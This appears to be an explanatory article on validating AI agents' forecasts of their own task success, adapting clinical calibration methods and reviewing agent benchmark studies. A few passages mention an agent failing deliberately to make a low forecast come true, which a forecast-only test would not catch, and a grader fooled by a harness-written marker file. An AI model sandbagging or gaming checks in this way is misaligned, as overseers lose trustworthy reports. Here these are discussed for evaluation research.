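# Validating an AI agent's predictions of its own success before it acts

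## Self-estimates and the clinical methods for testing them

Before an AI agent starts a task, it can state how likely it is to succeed. The person who sets the task can use that forecast to decide whether the agent should go ahead, leave the task alone or pass it to someone else. The forecast helps only if it is reliable enough for that decision. Doctors have long faced the same problem because they choose treatments partly on estimated probabilities, and medical statisticians have developed methods for testing such estimates. No published study appears to have applied all of these methods to an agent's forecasts, so the case for using them rests partly on experiments with agents and partly on analogy with medicine.

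*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who has to fix an error in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. Before she gives the bug report to a coding agent, she asks for the chance of success. The estimate is 72%, on the grounds that the issue is clear, the error message points to the cause, and the fix follows patterns already in the code. It rises to 78% while the agent works and to 92% once the patch is complete. A final reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

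One failure does not show that a forecast of 72% was wrong, because an agent with a 72% chance of success should still fail about 28 times in 100. Judging the estimates requires many tasks. Over 100 programming tasks, the estimates in this study were far higher than the agents' actual success rates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose AI model with access to tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, plus the code that connects them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks, with uncertain outcomes along the way and little or no human oversight. The engineer's 72% is a pre-execution estimate, which means it was made before any work on the task. It came from a second agent that runs on the same model as the coding agent.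 The second agent could read files, search the code and look through the code's history, but it could not run code or change anything, because an agent that had tried a fix might anchor on its own half-finished solution.

An agent's estimate of its own success can lead it to attempt the task, to abstain (nobody attempts it for now) or to defer (the task goes to a person or another system). Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attached monetary payoffs to the choice between attempting and abstaining. They offered language models a series of contracts to solve Python programming tasks, which the models could accept or decline. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive only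 when p is above one half. An agent that estimates its chance at 72% therefore expects to gain 44 cents per contract, but if its real success rate on such tasks is 30%, it loses 40 cents per contract on average.

A failed attempt can do harm beyond the wasted effort. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat existed, which left the traveller with no flight. An agent can take actions that cannot be undone, whereas a chatbot that only answers or declines a question risks at worst a wrong answer. An estimate made before execution catches only some of these cases. Of the benchmark's 263 pairs of tasks, 97 contained a reason to stop that surfaces only once the agent starts using its tools, such as a tool that fails or records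 that contradict each other.

### From P(IK) to P(IS)

Before AI agents were common, researchers were already asking language models how likely they were to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used two such probabilities. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is correct. The model estimates P(IK), the "probability that I know", from the question alone.

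To teach models to produce P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in a large trivia collection and checked them. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", so the target for that question was about two thirds. The models' estimates matched their success rates very well on trivia questions outside the training data, but often matched poorly on arithmetic, programming and story-completion tasks, where they were mostly too low.

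A model can have a high P(IK) without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model asked to name a composite number (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. If it picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) is 0.75 even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite. They also concede that a model might learn only how hard a question is for anyone, and nothing about itself. When they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A correct probability is useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a task, even if it doesn't come from self-knowledge.

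Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to whole tasks and call the result P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here I stands for the information available when the agent makes the estimate: the task description alone, the description and the code, or both of these and a record of the work so far. P(IS) applies to tasks such as fixing a bug through a long sequence of file edits, commands and test runs, any of which can go wrong, whereas P(IK) applies to questions such as the capital of France. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, estimates the probability of success at every step of the work. The agent's stated confidence should equal the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, and the agent or its operator can use it at each step to decide whether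 to continue, abstain or call in a human. Hathidara chose the final outcome over the correctness of the current step because long tasks usually have many valid routes, so "correct step" has no clear meaning.

### Clinical prediction models and their counterparts

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a health outcome from facts about a patient, to help with a medical decision. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise developers to decide first which patients the model is for, what outcome it predicts, in what setting, who will use it and which decision it informs. The same questions apply to an agent's forecast of its own success, and the answers are fairly similar.

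The medical example in the table is ADNEX, which estimates before an operation whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it throughout its guidance on testing such models.

| Clinical prediction model | ADNEX | Agent's self-estimate | The engineer's bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A woman with an ovarian tumour, awaiting surgery | Task | The authentication error |
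| Predictors | What doctors know before the operation | What the agent can see | The bug report and the code, read-only |
| Outcome | Malignant or benign | Graded success | The patch passes its tests or fails them |
| Hospital | An oncology centre, or a hospital that refers patients to one | Deployment setting | The engineer's own code and tools |
| Treatment threshold | More extensive surgery at 10% or above | Gate | The lowest probability at which she lets the agent start |

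The 10% threshold reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations are acceptable for each one that a malignant tumour warrants. Setting a gate for an agent requires the same kind of judgement about how many failed attempts are acceptable for each success.

Some clinical rules apply to agents almost unchanged. Efthimiou and colleagues allow only predictors that are available when the doctor makes the prognosis, and for the same reason an agent may not run code before giving a pre-execution estimate. They also cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, 44 of which needed measurements that primary care or ordinary hospitals were unlikely to take. An agent's estimates would have the same weakness if researchers tested them when the agent could see the full code, but a company used them when it could see only bug reports.

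Agents are easier to study than patients in one respect, because an agent can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. The share of successes then approximates the probability the agent was supposed to state. The 30 sampled answers per trivia question served this purpose. Nobody can observe a patient's individual probability, because the illness runs its course only once.

The analogy is limited because the agent making the forecast also performs the task. ADNEX has no influence on whether a tumour is malignant, whereas an agent's success depends on what it does after giving its estimate. An agent could therefore make a low estimate come true by failing deliberately, a problem medicine never had to solve. Hathidara trains agents with a score of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. By that score alone, an agent that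 states 0% and then fails does as well as one that states 100% and succeeds. The training also rewards success directly, which discourages deliberate failure, but a test of the forecasts alone would not detect it. Giving the forecast to a separate agent, as in the engineer's case, weakens the link between forecast and action but does not remove it if both agents run on the same model.

Agents also change faster than clinical models. ADNEX was developed on patients from 1999 to 2012. A later study, transIOTA, tested the same model on women from 2015 to 2019, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. An agent's tasks can shift in the same way, and its provider can also replace the underlying model overnight, which changes both the forecasts and the success rate. On the same 100 programming tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested had success rates between 22% and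 35%. A good test result therefore applies to only one version of an agent, and each new version needs its own test.

Medicine does not consistently follow its own methods. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* draws on a registry at Tufts and covers 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease. A search for tests of these models on patients from other datasets found none for 807 of them, or 58%.

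### Discrimination and calibration

Forecasts can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. They discriminate well if tasks that succeed tend to get higher estimates than tasks that fail. Good calibration means that the estimates match actual success rates, so about 70 of every 100 tasks given a 70% estimate succeed. The ten invented tasks below show how well forecasts can do on one measure while doing badly on the other.

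| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% | 72% |
| Result | success | success | success | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The estimates rank the tasks perfectly, since every success has a higher estimate than every failure, but they are far too high. Of the five tasks with estimates of 90% or more, 60% succeeded, and none of the five with estimates from 72% to 80% did. An engineer who trusted these estimates and let the agent start any task with an estimate of at least 70% would approve all ten tasks, and seven would fail. A threshold of 93% would have approved exactly the three successes, but she could not have known to choose it before seeing the results.

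AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the share of all success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher estimate, with ties counting half. The ten tasks give 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, all in the right order, so the AUROC is 1; guessing would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new probabilities would advise against extensive surgery even for the women at greatest risk.

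Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts forecasts into groups with similar estimates, takes the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (tasks in group ÷ all tasks) × |average estimate − success rate|

With the two groups of five above, the gaps are 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34 and 0.76 − 0 = 0.76, and the ECE is 0.55. The result depends on how the estimates are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, while Hathidara uses ten equal intervals of the probability scale, so their figures are not strictly comparable. ECE also does not show whether estimates are too high or too low, which is one reason medical statisticians prefer calibration plots and the calibration intercept and slope.

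The Brier score reflects both qualities at once. It is the average squared distance between the estimate p and the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The predictions for the ten tasks have a Brier score of 0.46, where zero is perfect. A forecaster who gave every task a 30% chance, matching the overall success rate, would score much better, at 0.21, and would have no calibration error. But those forecasts would be useless for choosing between tasks, with an AUROC of 0.5.

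None of these measures includes the consequences of a wrong decision, and a model that ranks slightly better can lead to much worse decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison, on data from two million patients, of two British models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would select 110.

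## Defining what is predicted, by which agent and at what moment

The engineer has to specify five things before anyone can check her figure of 72%: the agent that will do the work, including its tools and budget; the kind of task; the information the forecaster can see; when the forecast is made; and the test of success, including who or what applies it. If any of these changes, a well-calibrated estimate of 72% can become badly wrong.

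Medical researchers have two checklists for studies of prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that every such study should report. Collins and colleagues warn that the list does not measure quality, since a study can describe a bad design in full. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging quality, 18 of them about tests of a finished model. Answering "no" to any of these 18 indicates a possible risk of bias, meaning that the reported performance may be systematically too good or too bad. Moons and colleagues assess applicability separately, because a sound study of one group of patients may reveal little about another.

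Both checklists are for medicine. The last column below adapts some of their items to agents by analogy.

| What to settle | Clinical item | Source | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Describe how the study calculated its predictions | Collins and colleagues | Give the model version, prompts, tools, reasoning setting and step budget, for the forecaster as well as the agent that does the work |
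| Tasks | Do the inclusions and exclusions leave a representative dataset? | Moons and colleagues | Do the tasks resemble those the gate will face? |
| Information | Are the predictors available when the model is in use? | Moons and colleagues | Does the forecaster see only what it will see in deployment? |
| Moment | State how and when the study measured each predictor | Collins and colleagues | State how many steps and how much reasoning came before the estimate |
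| Success label | Do assessors judge the outcome without knowing the predictors? | Moons and colleagues | Does the grader work without seeing the estimate? |

### The agent and the tasks

Identifying an agent requires specifying its harness (the prompts, control flow and stopping rules around the model) as well as the model itself. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) changed only the harness around GPT-5.5. On 32 customer-service tasks, all of them possible, the agent completed 19 with the original harness and 9 with a harness that an automated search had picked for handling impossible tasks well. Each harness had only one run per task, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate, but a forecast of 60% would have been about right for the first agent and about twice the observed success rate of the second.

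The correct prediction also depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed. Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to solve a problem in a single attempt. An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts should predict 30% for a single attempt, but about 66% (1 − 0.7³) for at least one success if the operator allows three independent attempts and can recognise a success.

The choice of tasks can fix the success rate in advance. For their experiment with paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues started from 1,140 Python problems and kept the 271 that every model solved and the 193 that every model failed. They then drew equally from both groups so that a model would gain nothing by accepting or declining everything. This selection suited their purpose, but it removed 59% of the problems, including all those on which the models differed. On the remaining tasks, a model that based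 its predictions only on how hard a problem is for models in general would look as self-aware as one that based them on its own abilities. The design also set the success rate at 50%, so the calibration results may not apply to a company with a different mix of work.

Researchers also have to decide what to do when an agent gives no usable estimate. Hathidara counts a missing or garbled estimate as 50%. On recorded runs of an untrained agent in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the AUROC was 0.517 under this rule, close to guessing, and 0.610 on the steps where the agent stated a confidence. The lower figure therefore partly reflects the agent's failure to follow the required format.

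### Leakage before the estimate

Moons and colleagues use "data leakage" for cases where data used to develop a model are also used to test it, making the results look too good. Tests of an agent's forecasts can have this problem too, such as when researchers adjust and test the estimates on the same tasks. But an agent can also do the task, or much of it, before it gives its forecast.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often where the user cannot see them. If someone asks such a model whether it could solve a short Python problem, it may write the function in its hidden reasoning, check it and then report its confidence in the result. That report is a judgement of a finished answer, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), even though it looks like a pre-execution estimate, which they call P(IK).

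Barkan and colleagues dealt with this by setting the reasoning budget to zero and asking for only a percentage. This keeps the forecast ahead of any written solution, but it also prevents the model from thinking about how hard the problem is, and the results apply to an agent that works without reasoning. An agent allowed to reason has a different success rate and probably makes different estimates. The researchers describe the exclusion of hidden reasoning as a significant limitation.

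Kaddour and colleagues let the forecaster reason freely but gave it read-only access to the code. Their tasks were also much larger. The fixes changed an average of 107 lines across about four files, and attempts took up to roughly 15 minutes. A forecaster might still draft part of a fix in its reasoning, but it could not run the draft to find out whether it worked. The code history it can read must stop before the real fix, or it could look up the answer.

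Read-only access is the better choice for long tasks, because it tests something close to the agent people would use. On short problems it does little to prevent a capable model from working out the solution before it makes its estimate, since the model can do so without running any code. Which problems count as short also changes as models improve. Researchers who allow reasoning should therefore report how much of it came before the estimate and, where they can read it, whether it already contained a solution.

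Whether a hidden attempt makes an estimate less useful depends on the estimate's purpose. A forecast that uses as much computation as the task itself does little to help an engineer avoid wasting computation on attempts that will fail. The same forecast may still work well for preventing damage, as when an agent works out an entire rebooking and warns of failure before it changes the traveller's ticket.

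Some estimates that look like forecasts are made just after the agent starts work. In their experiment on longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues first asked for an estimate after the agent had used a tool once. Hathidara's agents state their confidence after choosing their first action but before seeing its result. This delay matters much more if the first action is cancelling a flight than if it is opening a file.

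### Feasibility and success

An agent can fail because a task is too hard for it or because nobody could do it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the second case with an agent that must recover eleven records when only five ever existed. They define feasibility as a property of the task: a task is feasible if its requirements and the available environment allow a proper completion. Success also depends on the model and its harness. A task may be infeasible because something it needs is missing, or because its requirements conflict or are too vague. In some of their tasks, the obstacle appears only during the work, for example when an agent looks up an order and finds that it belongs to a different customer.

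If an infeasible task can never count as a success, the two probabilities are related as follows:

P(success) = P(feasible) × P(success | feasible)

An estimate of 45% doesn't show whether failure is more likely to come from the task or from the agent. The task could be 90% likely to be feasible, with the agent completing half of such tasks when they are feasible. Or it could be 50% likely to be feasible, with the agent completing it 90% of the time if it is. In the first case, an engineer might pass the task to a stronger agent. In the second, she should check the request, since a stronger agent would face the same obstacle.

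An agent can judge feasibility well even if it completes few tasks. Chen and colleagues asked agents for the probability that a task was feasible, using 32 feasible and 32 infeasible customer-service tasks. The harness with the best AUROC for feasibility (0.858) completed only 9 of the feasible tasks, while the original harness had the worst AUROC (0.631) and completed 19. The exact figures are uncertain with so few tasks, but they justify testing predictions of whether a task can be done separately from predictions of whether a particular agent will do it.

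The success label also has to match the question the agent is asked. Some benchmarks reward an agent for recognizing that a task is impossible, stopping, and giving the right reason. Success on these benchmarks means responding correctly, which may mean doing nothing, so an agent's forecast of its chance of completing the task doesn't match the label.

### One task, many attempts

The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The quantity to predict is therefore a rate, q: the share of successes over many attempts under the same conditions. If the agent states a probability p and makes one attempt, its expected Brier score is

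(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures the error in the forecast, and the second comes from chance. When q is 0.7, even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Repeated attempts help to separate the two, although a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points after 6 attempts and 9 after 30.

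More attempts at the same few tasks cannot replace a larger set of tasks. When Hathidara tested an untrained agent on 128 household tasks, the agent either always succeeded or always failed on all but 20 of them, so further attempts at those tasks would have added little. For the same reason, Hathidara calculates uncertainty for the live agents by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts.

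Repeated attempts also make AUROC harder to interpret. In this study the agent states its confidence at every step, and each step is labelled with the final outcome of its attempt. AUROC may be high because the agent recognises easy tasks, because it notices when an attempt is going well, or merely because its confidence changes as the attempt gets longer. Hathidara separates these explanations with four versions of AUROC, each comparing different pairs of estimates.

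| Version | Which estimates it compares | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Easy tasks, promising attempts, position in the attempt |
| Between-task | The same pairs, with the task's average confidence in place of each estimate | Easy tasks |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task; the score is the average over tasks with both outcomes | Promising attempts, position in the attempt |
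| Depth-matched within-task | As within-task, but only steps with the same number | Promising attempts |

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An agent attempts two tasks four times each and gives one estimate before each attempt.

| Task | Estimates before successful attempts | Estimates before failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90%, 85%, 80% | 85% |
| Hard | 25% | 30%, 25%, 20% |

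There are 4 × 4 = 16 success–failure pairs. Nine compare a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, all in the right order. One compares a success on the hard task with a failure on the easy one and is in the wrong order. The remaining six compare attempts at the same task and score three points in total, the same as guessing. The pooled AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. The between-task AUROC is also 0.75, while the within-task AUROC is 0.5. Since every estimate came before the first step, the depth-matched score is 0.5 too. The agent's estimates distinguish the easy task from the hard one, but they don't predict which attempts at the same task will succeed.

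This is not a defect in a gate that decides which tasks to start, because nothing distinguishes one attempt at a task from another before it begins. An ideal forecaster would therefore give every attempt at a task the same estimate and have a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. The pooled score is misleading if the engineer relies on it to stop attempts halfway, or if all her tasks are about equally hard. It also overstates the value of the agent's predictions if she could have identified the easy task herself.

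The untrained agents that Hathidara tested show a similar pattern. Over the first three steps, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had a pooled AUROC of 0.689, a between-task AUROC of 0.825 and a within-task AUROC of only 0.606. With a model twice as large, the between-task AUROC was 0.830, but the within-task AUROC was 0.456, no better than chance.

The step at which the agent makes a prediction can matter even more. Pooled over all steps, the smaller agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.740. A rule that ignored confidence and gave each later step a lower score reached 0.817, because failed attempts tended to run longer. Over the first three steps, the same rule did no better than guessing.

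### When the success label is wrong

All of these measures depend on the grader being right. Programming tasks usually have automatic tests, but a patch can pass them and still be wrong, or fail them for a reason unrelated to the bug. Kaddour and colleagues note that success is harder to observe when an agent works on the web, and that much scientific work has no clear correct result to check against.

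Chen and colleagues showed one way a label can be wrong. In their tests, an agent could signal that a task was impossible by leaving a particular file. They deliberately set up a harness that wrote this file itself, and a check that looked only for the file then credited the agent with 53 of 64 impossible tasks. The agent had written none of the files, so its score fell to zero when they checked what had written each one.

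Smaller grading errors can distort calibration in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of faulty ones, regardless of the agent's estimate. If the true success rate is q, the measured rate is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.7q.

| True success rate | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate according to the grader | 27% | 41% | 55% | 69% | 83% |

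A perfectly calibrated agent would now seem to give estimates that are too low for hard tasks and too high for easy ones. Adjusting its estimates to fit these labels would make the estimates worse. An overconfident agent would look better than it is. If it stated 70% for tasks with a true success rate of 30%, the measured gap would be 29 points instead of 40. The damage is greatest on hard tasks, because there are more failures to accept by mistake. At a true success rate of 10%, two thirds of the recorded successes would be false. This grader would also reduce measured discrimination, lowering an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.71 if half of all attempts truly succeed.

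That arithmetic assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the estimates, which is doubtful when both come from the same model, since it may overrate a plausible but faulty solution both when forecasting and when grading. In Chen and colleagues' customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5 did the work, played the customer and judged parts of the result, and the researchers acknowledge that this judge was not independent. Evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. On 25 programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewers built on GPT gave GPT's patches an average 74% chance of being correct, against 51% for Gemini's. But reviewers built on Gemini also gave GPT's patches the higher average, 91% against 72%.

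A practical safeguard is to have people regrade a random sample of both passes and failures without seeing the estimates. If that sample shows what share of correct solutions the grader rejects (m) and what share of faulty ones it accepts (f), the true success rate follows from the reported one:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

For the invented grader, a reported rate of 41% gives a corrected rate of (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or 30%. The correction works for a group of tasks with similar estimates only if the grader makes the same share of mistakes in that group as elsewhere. The sample should therefore include tasks with both high and low estimates.

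## How accurate agents' estimates are before they act

Most studies of the estimates agents make before acting use programming tasks, because automatic tests can label many attempts with little effort. In nearly all of these studies, the estimates are too high, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. The evidence is less clear on how well the estimates rank tasks by likelihood of success. Most models rank short problems better than chance, but the samples of large, realistic tasks are too small to establish whether the same is true of them.

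### Short Python problems

Barkan and colleagues compared the most models. They asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) how likely they were to solve each of the 1,140 Python problems in a benchmark called BigCodeBench, and warned them that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. Each model then wrote its solutions in separate conversations.

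Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them, as measured by AUROC, but the more capable models were not generally better forecasters. The researchers ordered the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in capability and AUROC seemed to rise, but most of them still ranked problems less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

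Part of the Claude trend could come from better programming. Overconfidence here is the average forecast minus the success rate, so it shrinks when a model solves more problems but makes the same forecasts. BigCodeBench is also one of the four benchmarks used to rank the models' capability. But the Claude models probably did become somewhat better forecasters, because the other two families showed no trend even though their overconfidence was calculated the same way, and solving more problems doesn't by itself raise AUROC.

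### Changes to real software

Kaddour and colleagues studied a situation closer to the engineer's, testing GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. For each attempt, separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after it. Each cell below gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

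| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%; 0.62 | 99%; 0.53 | 64%; 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%; 0.53 | 87%; 0.49 | 58%; 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%; 0.51 | 80%; 0.64 | 37%; 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%; 0.53 | 67%; 0.64 | 17%; 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%; 0.58 | 77%; 0.51 | 61%; 0.55 |
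| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Average estimates made before starting the tasks were too high by 35 points for GPT, 77 for Gemini and 37 for Claude. Gemini's estimates were close to 100% for almost every task, so they could hardly be used to rank one task above another.

GPT's and Claude's rankings look better than Gemini's, but the figures are very uncertain. GPT's AUROC is 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75, and Claude's is 0.64, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.78. Both intervals include 0.50, the score expected from random guessing. Kaddour and colleagues give no interval for Gemini's 0.53, which is based on only 22 successes.

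Even if the rankings are real, the unadjusted probabilities were inaccurate. The Brier scores of the pre-execution estimates were 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. A forecaster who gave every task the model's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Nobody knows that rate exactly in advance, but a record of past tasks would give a fair approximation.

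Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models agreed on 87% of the tasks but were right on only 13% of those. A rule that let agents proceed only when their forecast was above 50% would have allowed most of the attempts that failed.

### Estimates during the work

In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, the agents monitoring the work became less confident as it went on and they had more information. Claude's average estimate fell from 31 points too high to 10 points too low. A fall in confidence is useful only if it is steeper for attempts that will fail, but the monitors' confidence fell almost equally for successes and failures. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points).

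Barkan and colleagues found that average confidence moved in the opposite direction for some models. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of repairs to real software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and it gave an estimate after each call and again after submitting its work. If an agent finished early, the researchers carried its latest estimate forward so that every step covered the same 499 tasks. Otherwise, the later steps would have included only the tasks that took longest, which are probably harder than average.

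All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the first steps and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence climbed quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, but it also kept rising slowly on the others. The four models, out of ten, that could reason before answering did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and ranking, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

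It isn't clear why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work rated its own chances. The other study used separate agents as monitors, with instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may have made them more doubtful even when the work was going well. The tasks and model versions also differed. A rule for stopping an agent when its confidence drops may not work on a setup other than the one it was developed on.

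### Does a finished solution mislead the judge?

For all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review afterwards, by 4 points for GPT, 2 for Gemini and 9 for Claude. This is surprising, because the reviewer could read the finished patch as well as the code. However, none of the differences was statistically significant. Even if timing made no difference, the earlier estimate would score higher in all three comparisons one time in eight if they were independent, and they were not, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks. Narrowing GPT's interval to 3 points either side would take roughly 1,700 tasks.

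Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, who then judges how the solution looks instead of considering what makes the task hard. In one example, involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an option in another program, which it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Telling reviewers to hunt for bugs raised AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, which fits this explanation, but it didn't raise AUROC for GPT.

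The average estimates give this account little support. If seeing a finished patch generally made reviewers too optimistic, their estimates should be higher than the forecasts. GPT's were only 3 points higher, Claude's were 3 points lower and Gemini's were 22 points lower. Anchoring could still happen on particular tasks, as it seems to have done with the browser setting. But to explain the drop in AUROC, it would have to raise confidence more on failures than on successes, which is hard to distinguish from the drop itself.

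Barkan and colleagues' results are evidence against anchoring as a general rule. Four of their ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after their first tool call. Several Sonnet models also recovered some lost accuracy when they looked back at their submissions. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that has made one tool call has already seen a little of the task.

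In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models hard web research questions from three benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question, and asked for a confidence score at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the final step, but halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the statistical measures they tried exceeded 0.60.

They trace the difference to agents changing direction. In one example, an agent must identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, gives up on that approach, searches using the Nobel Prize clue, and finally combines the two clues. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% referred to searches it was about to abandon. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average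 was more than eight.

Agents changed course less often on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Early choices in these tasks leave files and settings behind, so they matter more to the result. Three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through the tasks, and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. The halfway figures need some caution, since the halfway point is known only once an attempt has finished. In the web tasks, Li and colleagues also excluded attempts of fewer than 11 steps from the step-by-step comparison, which probably removed many easy questions and made the early estimates look worse.

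A finished attempt may help the judge only when it provides evidence of being right, which would explain these results. An agent that has found the headmaster can check him against every clue, and an agent that repairs code can run commands and see what happens. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the patched code but not run it, so they had to judge it mostly by whether it looked right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) offers some support from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, where failed attempts tend to look clean. Stated confidence after the work had an average AUROC of 0.72 there, well below the figure for web research. No experiment seems to have varied this evidence while keeping the model and tasks fixed, so the explanation is still a guess.

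For the engineer, the main advantage of a forecast made before the work is that it can prevent a harmful or wasteful attempt, which a review afterward cannot do. The evidence doesn't show that a forecast also ranks tasks by likelihood of success better than a review does.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies. No published study appears to report estimates of success made before acting by the leading closed models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.1. The most recent direct measurement is in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two small models that can run on a consumer device.

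Each model estimated its chance of completing a command-line task from the description alone. The researchers averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of 32 attempts. They used 100 tasks from TBLite and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each average forecast below is the success rate plus the reported overestimate.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Average forecast | Overestimate |
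|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

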